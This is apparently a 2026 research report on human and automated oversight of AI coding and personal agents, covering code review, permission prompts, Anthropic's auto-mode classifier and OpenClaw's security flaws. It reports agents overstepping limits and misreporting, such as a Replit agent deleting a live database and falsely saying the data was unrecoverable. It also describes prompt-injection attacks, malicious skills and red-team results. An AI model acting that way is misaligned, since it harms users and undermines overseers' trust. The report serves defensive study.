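Anthropic's study offers some reassurance about quality. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as human-written code. But adoption was not random, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. The engineers who adopted agents first may have been better at checking their work, or may have had tasks that suited agents better.

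### Google DeepMind's slower account

In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

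The 88% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's approval rules, because a person who tells an agent to change its approach has steered the work but may never read the finished code. The finding about progress is more useful because it concerns a result the company wants. If progress depended mostly on computing power or on choosing the right experiments, Anthropic could merge ten times as many changes without its models improving any faster. In that case, human review could limit how much code is merged without slowing the company's progress.

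In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI that helps to build its successors. The company had released several new models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. The two statements may also describe different things, since AI can contribute to a model's training without making the overall trend steeper. The October report is the better evidence for the months it covers because it rests on measurements, but the newest models came out some time after those months.

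### Open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers face a harder version of the problem, because strangers can send them as many changes as they like. GitHub, which hosts much of this software, handled about a billion commits (saved code changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A maintainer may reject a change that passes the tests because it is clumsy, duplicates something or takes the project in the wrong direction. Anthropic described SWE-bench, a standard benchmark in which models fix real bugs and must pass the project's tests, as saturated by June. In October, the coding company Cognition launched a stricter benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result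 in Anthropic's comparison. A maintainer receiving changes of that quality would have to read about two for every one they merged. The benchmark's tasks may be harder than typical contributions, but many contributors also use weaker models and check the results less carefully.

*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026), a February essay by an experienced open-source developer, compares a growing queue of changes to an overflowing bathtub. A bigger bathtub would still overflow. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests open at the time. If 60 changes arrive each day and the maintainers can read 50, the queue reaches 2,500 in 250 days and keeps growing. Old pull requests also go stale as the surrounding code changes, and their authors may lose interest before anyone replies.

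One remedy is to accept fewer changes. Ronacher's example is the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people it does not already trust and sometimes pauses all contributions. Human review clearly limits what gets merged here, since a change that nobody has time to read does not go in. This approach is easier for volunteers than for a company, because they lose little by turning away a stranger's work, and no customer or employer is waiting for it. It disadvantages capable newcomers, who have fewer ways to earn trust.

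The other remedy is to automate more of the review, though Ronacher doubts that it can be fully automated. If a capable model has already criticised a change as thoroughly as it can, the person who sees it next may have little to add and will tend to approve it without much thought. But Ronacher holds that machines cannot be accountable, so a person still has to understand what they produce, and people will remain the bottleneck as long as they are responsible for the code.

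Companies can separate responsibility for a change from reading every line of it, though this argument treats them as one thing. A newspaper editor, for example, answers for articles that other people checked. The Claude Code team has adopted a similar rule: "You land it, you own it". The rule works reasonably well when the owner can notice and undo a fault, such as a broken button, but less well when a change leaks customers' records, because reverting the change does not get the records back and blaming the owner does not help the customers.

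### Companies that kept or restored human approval

Some firms have tightened their rules after an accident. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while building an application for the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate the databases used for development from those used by customers, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not alter anything.

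Code review would probably not have prevented this, because the agent did the damage by running a command, not by proposing a change that someone could read first. Replit's main remedy was to have the agent work on a separate database, rather than to require human approval. The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction, which was only text, but an agent working on a separate database has no means of deleting the live one. Such a barrier protects customers without taking up anyone's attention, so it is often a better first step than adding another reviewer.

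Amazon's case bears more directly on review, but the facts are disputed. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, the outages are poor evidence that agents write dangerous code. The reported rule would leave more changes waiting for senior engineers, who are fewer and whose time costs more. It would improve safety only if they had enough time to read the changes properly.

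A survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggests that caution may have spread during the summer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organisations using autonomous agents either let some changes go live after automated checks alone or were working towards this within a year. By August, that figure had fallen to 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations using agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, limited to low-risk agents or changes.

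VentureBeat had only 140 respondents in August, and 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. With a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But the respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's were a separate group. More of the August group made final decisions about buying AI (53%, against 44% in July). Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the changed mix does not explain the drop.

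The share of survey respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups of respondents probably differed in ways that their job titles do not capture. That difference may explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

The August respondents had reason for caution. Of those whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers saw. When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, human review was the most popular answer, at 30%. The figure in July was 31%, so even if more companies had decided to keep a person in charge, they were no more likely than before to put spending on human review first.

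## Permission prompts in coding agents

A code reviewer can reject an agent's change before it reaches anyone, but a command that deletes files does its damage as soon as it runs, so coding agents at first asked the user before each such action. By mid-2026, many Claude Code users had turned these permission prompts off or seemed to approve them by reflex, and in August Anthropic made an automated check the default for most plans. In a controlled test, the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, though the people were paid testers with nothing of their own at risk.

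### Why agents asked first

By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this setting in March 2026 as purposely conservative. The company had reason for caution. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists internal incidents in which agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeager agents that, in trying to finish the job, went further than anyone had asked.

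If an agent asks for permission 100 times during a task and each answer takes ten seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes answering prompts. The bigger problem is that users can't leave a long task unattended. If the first prompt appears just after the user leaves for an hour-long lunch, the agent does nothing until the user returns.

Some companies kept the prompts for a while despite that drawback. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes Nuro, a self-driving technology company that thought it too dangerous to let engineers skip the prompts. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had begun building a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. The prompts did hold back Nuro's agents, which ran more slowly because the company would not do without a check.

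### How users answered

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company gave in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejects only dangerous actions will approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, and a single command leaves less room for such preferences. The 39% does show that the same users will push back when the question interests them.

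The settings are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half had written rules that approved certain shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let practically any command through. All these users had at least partly bypassed the human check.

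The more often people have to approve something, the less attention they pay to it, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a Chinese-language beginner's guide, timwei (2026) recalls a joke name for programmers in this position, "Yes engineers". The guide also quotes an acknowledgment in Claude Code's official advice that by the tenth approval a user is clicking through and no longer reviewing.

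Poor prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains. These are all reports of harm, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

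In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what to let an agent do. Most were comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Trust and time pressure changed how closely they looked at requests. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approval as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not do this, since repeated approval may only reflect tiredness.

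### What changes with experience

Anthropic had already studied how people's habits develop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, drew on millions of interactions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user steps in.)

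Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety monitoring. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who have turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so their interruption rate should rise even if they watch no more closely than before. Interrupting can also come too late to stop a harmful command.

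The same study proposed a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and better software contributed. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

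If Anthropic is right, trust and oversight were holding agents back more than ability was. But the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and many users may have had only small jobs. Unused ability is a sign that agents were held back only if users had longer tasks that they would have handed over if they could. Anthropic also warns against comparing the 45 minutes with METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time.

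### An automated check on each action

In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode for Claude Code. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions that are not plainly routine and allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The check is meant to catch such mismatches between request and action, and the classifier caught this one.

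Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the extra computing. By late September, new versions started in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Like the air brake on passenger trains, the check seemed likely to increase output as well as safety, which probably helps explain how fast it spread.

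It did not remove people entirely. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

### The planted command

To compare the automated check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The automated check judged the same commands.

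The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
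| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check stopped 137 of the 143 commands that the testers had stopped (96%), and many others that they had not. For these testers and these commands, it therefore fully replaced human approval. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Tiredness can explain only a small part of the failure, because even relatively fresh testers let about five in six dangerous commands through.

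### What the rates would mean for a company

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month that would trigger a prompt, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous actions. The number that would run is

100 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 86 with people approving each action

100 × (1 − 0.89) = 11 with the automated check

With the prompts switched off, all 100 would run, so human approval at the testers' average rate is much closer to no check than to the automated check. If the company's staff performed like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, 95 would run.

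The check would also block some harmless actions. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the company would have about 400 mistaken blocks a month and 89 correct ones, so roughly four in five blocks would be false alarms. These would be tolerable because a blocked agent usually tries another route instead of stopping work.

The comparison between 86 and 11 depends on the amount of work, but not on the assumed danger rate. If removing prompts led the company to run eight times as many actions, 88 dangerous ones would get through each month, slightly more than before. Anthropic reports a far smaller increase in output. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. If actions rose in proportion, about 14 dangerous ones would run each month. Those who adopted the mode may already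 have been keener users, so it may account for only part of the 25%. Every additional pull request also still needs review.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully than someone paid to complete a coding exercise, so 13.6% is probably too low for an experienced engineer working on an important system. A careful engineer could do several times better and still fall well short of 89%.

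The check may also do worse on real cases, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. It later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, to test the check with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after changes. These results don't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, but they show that some harmful actions get through.

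Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

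This evidence is useful because real projects were at stake, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072 cases per 1,000 sessions, against 0.063 in manual mode). Users also chose their own mode, and careful users may have chosen differently from careless ones. Auto-mode sessions probably contain more actions, though, which would make a lower rate per session more impressive.

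### Cursor's figures

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has adopted a similar check and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of their agents' actions blocked. The two blocking rates aren't directly comparable, because the 4% covers only reviewed actions and most actions never reach the new check, but the change for those customers must have been large.

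Anthropic's closest comparable figures are that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a blocked action. All these figures measure convenience rather than protection, since a check that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor tested its check on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed. We can therefore say that Cursor has removed most of the delay, but not how much protection it has kept.

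### A test in which people did as well

An independent experiment suggests that people are more capable supervisors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes 113 people without software backgrounds supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for actions such as spending money or deleting things.

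The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Based on Yan's counts, the blocking rates were very roughly 40% with rules, 60% with human approval and 54% with automated review. The gap between human approval and automated review is too small to mean much with groups of this size, but it is far smaller than the 75-point gap in Anthropic's study.

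The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, more than a third of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many ordinary ones. People seem to judge reasonably well when problems are common and easy to read, but poorly when problems are rare.

The results are also evidence against letting users write their own rules, a popular compromise meant to keep people in charge with fewer prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them at the time.

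### Whether supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agent design causes much of this failure. Users must pursue a goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code which passes its tests must be correct. The paper also argues that, over months, users do less of the underlying work themselves and so lose the skill they need to notice mistakes.

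Permission prompts could also distort training. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely.

The argument builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about factories and aircraft. It pointed out that designers who automate a process leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, usually including watching for rare failures. Vigilance research from 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also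 fade with disuse, even though emergencies require more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's solution for rare faults was an automatic alarm, and Anthropic's classifier is close to that. But she also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working, since operators watch a reliable alarm no more closely than a reliable machine. The same question applies to the classifier, because a user who has seen no harm in six months has little reason to check what it lets through.

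Mitchell and colleagues' claim that attention fails within a session has stronger support than their claim that supervising agents erodes skill over months. Anthropic's testers and Bainbridge's sources both suggest that attention fails, while the claim about skill rests more on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and on developers' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to form stable habits.

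Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having users record their own view before they see the agent's. Breaks would at best restore people's early-session performance, which was only 17% in Anthropic's study. A more promising idea is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's study did this once per person, and a company could do it routinely to find out whether its human review works. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failures, arguing that operators would stop trusting the system. Slightly less trust in agents might help, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such tests for workplace surveillance.

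### Reviewing plans and results instead

The main alternative is to have people review plans and finished work instead of single commands. In its February study, Anthropic argued that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advised governments not to require approval of every action. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports having people review them, since users clearly engage with them. Plans also give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approval prompts for single commands, the most common kind, usually show the least.

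But an agent can follow a sensible plan for an hour, hit an obstacle and then improvise. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

People may also defer to agents on the larger questions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 data analysts worked with a coding agent on a policy recommendation. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial shows that people can approve a decision and feel responsible for it while contributing little to it.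 It doesn't show that they would accept a bad plan, since both options were defensible.

Reviewing results also comes too late for actions that can't be undone. In the February study, Claude judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's developer service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked permission only for these, it would prompt about eight times in 1,000 actions instead of hundreds, few enough for someone to read each prompt properly. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. An engineer at Gusto approves each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let the agent message other people without asking. This leaves people to approve the actions where their attention matters most, provided that they or the software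 can recognise those actions in advance.

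## Personal agents that spread before they were secure

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, had serious security flaws when it reached a wide audience in early 2026, and nobody knew how to protect such an agent completely. Hobbyists installed it anyway. Some banks, government offices and large companies were more careful, and a few held off on using it.

### How OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer and connects a model such as Claude or DeepSeek to the owner's email, calendar, files and command line. The owner gives it jobs through an ordinary messaging app. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, earlier tools for building agents required users to write code, whereas anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. One of the project's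 maintainers, however, warned that it was far too dangerous for people who couldn't run a command line.

By 2 March, 247,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which shows interest but not use. Its add-ons are better evidence of use. OpenClaw users share *skills*, mostly written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, through a public registry called ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 about three months later, with 62 million total downloads. OpenClaw says that people were creating 4.5 million new "claws" a week by the summer. That rate would produce 234 million in a year, so the figure probably includes many repeat or automated installations.

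The boom faded fairly quickly. Far fewer new skills appeared in May than in March, and changes to OpenClaw's main code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June.

### What went wrong

By 31 January, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet, though some may still have required a password, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. A more serious flaw let a malicious web page take over an agent after its owner clicked one link. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in late January, a few days before the public learned of it, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread attacks.

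Criminals also used the add-on registry to spread malware. Researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency traders, and their documentation tricked people into installing the malware. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish a skill. *VeriGrey* (2026) adds that the second most downloaded skill let agents find and install other skills on their own. People were still finding malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs, according to Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026).

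Some of the damage involved no attacker. In February an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to an AI alignment director at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it, according to a Business Insider headline cited in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). A computer science student found that his agent had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches, which he had not asked it to do.

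Steinberger has defended the project's record. According to OpenClaw, people filed 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, and the maintainers closed 746 as invalid and accepted and published 535, still about five a day. In a widely read study, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complained that they had switched off the guardrails and used no sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach). His complaint about the guardrails is fair, but the one about the sandbox is weaker because version 2.0, released at the end of August, still did not turn the sandbox on by default.

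### Why an agent obeys a stranger

Fixing bugs in OpenClaw's code does not stop prompt injection, because the weakness is in the language model. The owner's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Training can make the model more likely to follow the owner instead of the email, but does not guarantee that it will.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the difficulty by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written website runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. The NCSC article, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives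 the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a request for approval in a CV, and the model may act on it.

How much harm this does depends on what the agent can reach. An agent is especially exposed if it has access to private data, reads text written by strangers and can send messages, a combination security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An OpenClaw agent that manages an inbox has all three, so a planted email could get it to forward the owner's tax documents to the sender. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft. If the agent can't send anything out, it can't leak the documents, although it could still delete them or give the owner a false summary. Blocking messages isn't enough to cut off outside communication, because opening a web page also sends information out.

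### Whether anyone can solve it

The NCSC article said prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI's statement is more credible because the company was selling a browser agent and had little to gain from making it.

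The two organisations emphasised different responses. OpenAI trained a model to attack its own agent, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The attacking model could try out an attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise its attempt. In one demonstration, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found. This makes attacks harder, but the agent can still fail against one that nobody has thought of.

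David C puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what a hijacked agent can do. One simple rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but could not open the owner's files or send messages as the owner. In Hughes's terms, this changes the critical problem from making the model ignore planted instructions to limiting what a fooled model can do, which engineers can solve with familiar methods. The drawback is that the rule removes much of what people wanted from OpenClaw, because an agent that answers strangers' emails using the owner's calendar needs the access that the rule forbids.

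The article also advises that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. David C worries that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection, in which websites adopted databases long before most sites had dealt with the risk. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of data leaks.

### The Trajectory Labs test

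By the middle of 2026, the best models had become much harder to fool. In July, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, compared Anthropic's Claude Code agent with OpenAI's Codex. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
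| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models with no automated check | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Almost every attack on the Claude models failed even without auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on actions, which also scans incoming text for planted instructions. Anthropic presented the zero as a success for auto mode, but if the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to none is too small to show that the check helped. OpenAI's figures are better evidence for automated checks, since Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720.

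Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. When an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/*n*:

3/720 ≈ 0.4%

Each scenario ran ten times, so the trials were not independent. If a model nearly always responds the same way to a given scenario, the test is closer to 72 trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. A personal agent that reads hundreds of strangers' messages a week could run into trouble even at a much lower rate, though only a small share of those messages would contain attacks.

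The bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models under test. This was fair to OpenAI, whose model also faced attacks designed for a different model, but a determined criminal would tune an attack against the model the victim uses. The test also left out the protections built into each company's browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. OpenClaw was not part of the test, and its owners can choose much weaker models.

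### Attackers who adapt

Public contests come closer to how real attackers behave. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

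A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The contest provides some support for this kind of calculation, because successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. But contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

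They also point out that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences that had perfect scores in earlier tests, so the organisers keep repeating the contest with new scenarios and newer models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, they had run it again several times by August 2026, and the developer was helping to pay for a three-week contest against agents already in commercial use.

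Later studies had mixed results. In October, *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across a range of mostly older models. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%), so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-5-Nano's 8.4%, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75% to 52.6% under attack.

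*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study of compliance documents, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models that had a perfect score in July. Attacks on Sonnet 5 worked 10.7% of the time on average, by far the lowest rate of the five. Attempts to override its instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time. If the study's five types of attack counted equally, attempts to make it falsify content must have worked almost half the time. That weakness matters because a check on an agent's actions is unlikely to detect a false sentence in a report.

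OpenClaw is also vulnerable because it keeps files of notes and skills that shape what it does later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested 12 attacks on these files using four models. Locking the files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also stopped the agent from making legitimate ones, so it could no longer learn.

### Identity, logs and vetting

If models will sometimes be fooled, the people around them need ways to limit, notice and repair the damage. OpenClaw spread when most of these were missing or new.

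A bank or an email service can't tell an agent that logs in with its owner's password from the owner, so it can't set stricter limits for the agent, and its records won't show which of them sent a message. *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Scout, which uses OpenClaw's technology, instead acts under its own identity and within permissions that the user's organisation sets.

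A separate identity helps only if the permissions attached to it are enforced throughout a job. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automated summary. A recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly when one agent's request passed through several steps. The auditors found that a long-running agent needs its permissions checked repeatedly, because an owner may withdraw access while the agent is working. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the flaws that needed action.

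Activity logs have improved as well. OpenClaw added better logging and monitoring in the spring, and every policy check in Scout leaves its own audit record, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft запускає Scout*. David C recommends recording failed tool calls in particular, since attackers usually have to practise and their failures can give early warning. But a complete log of a personal agent contains the owner's private messages, so it also needs protecting. Dziemian and colleagues add that such logs are usually too long for people to check properly, so an attack that leaves no trace in the final answer can go unnoticed.

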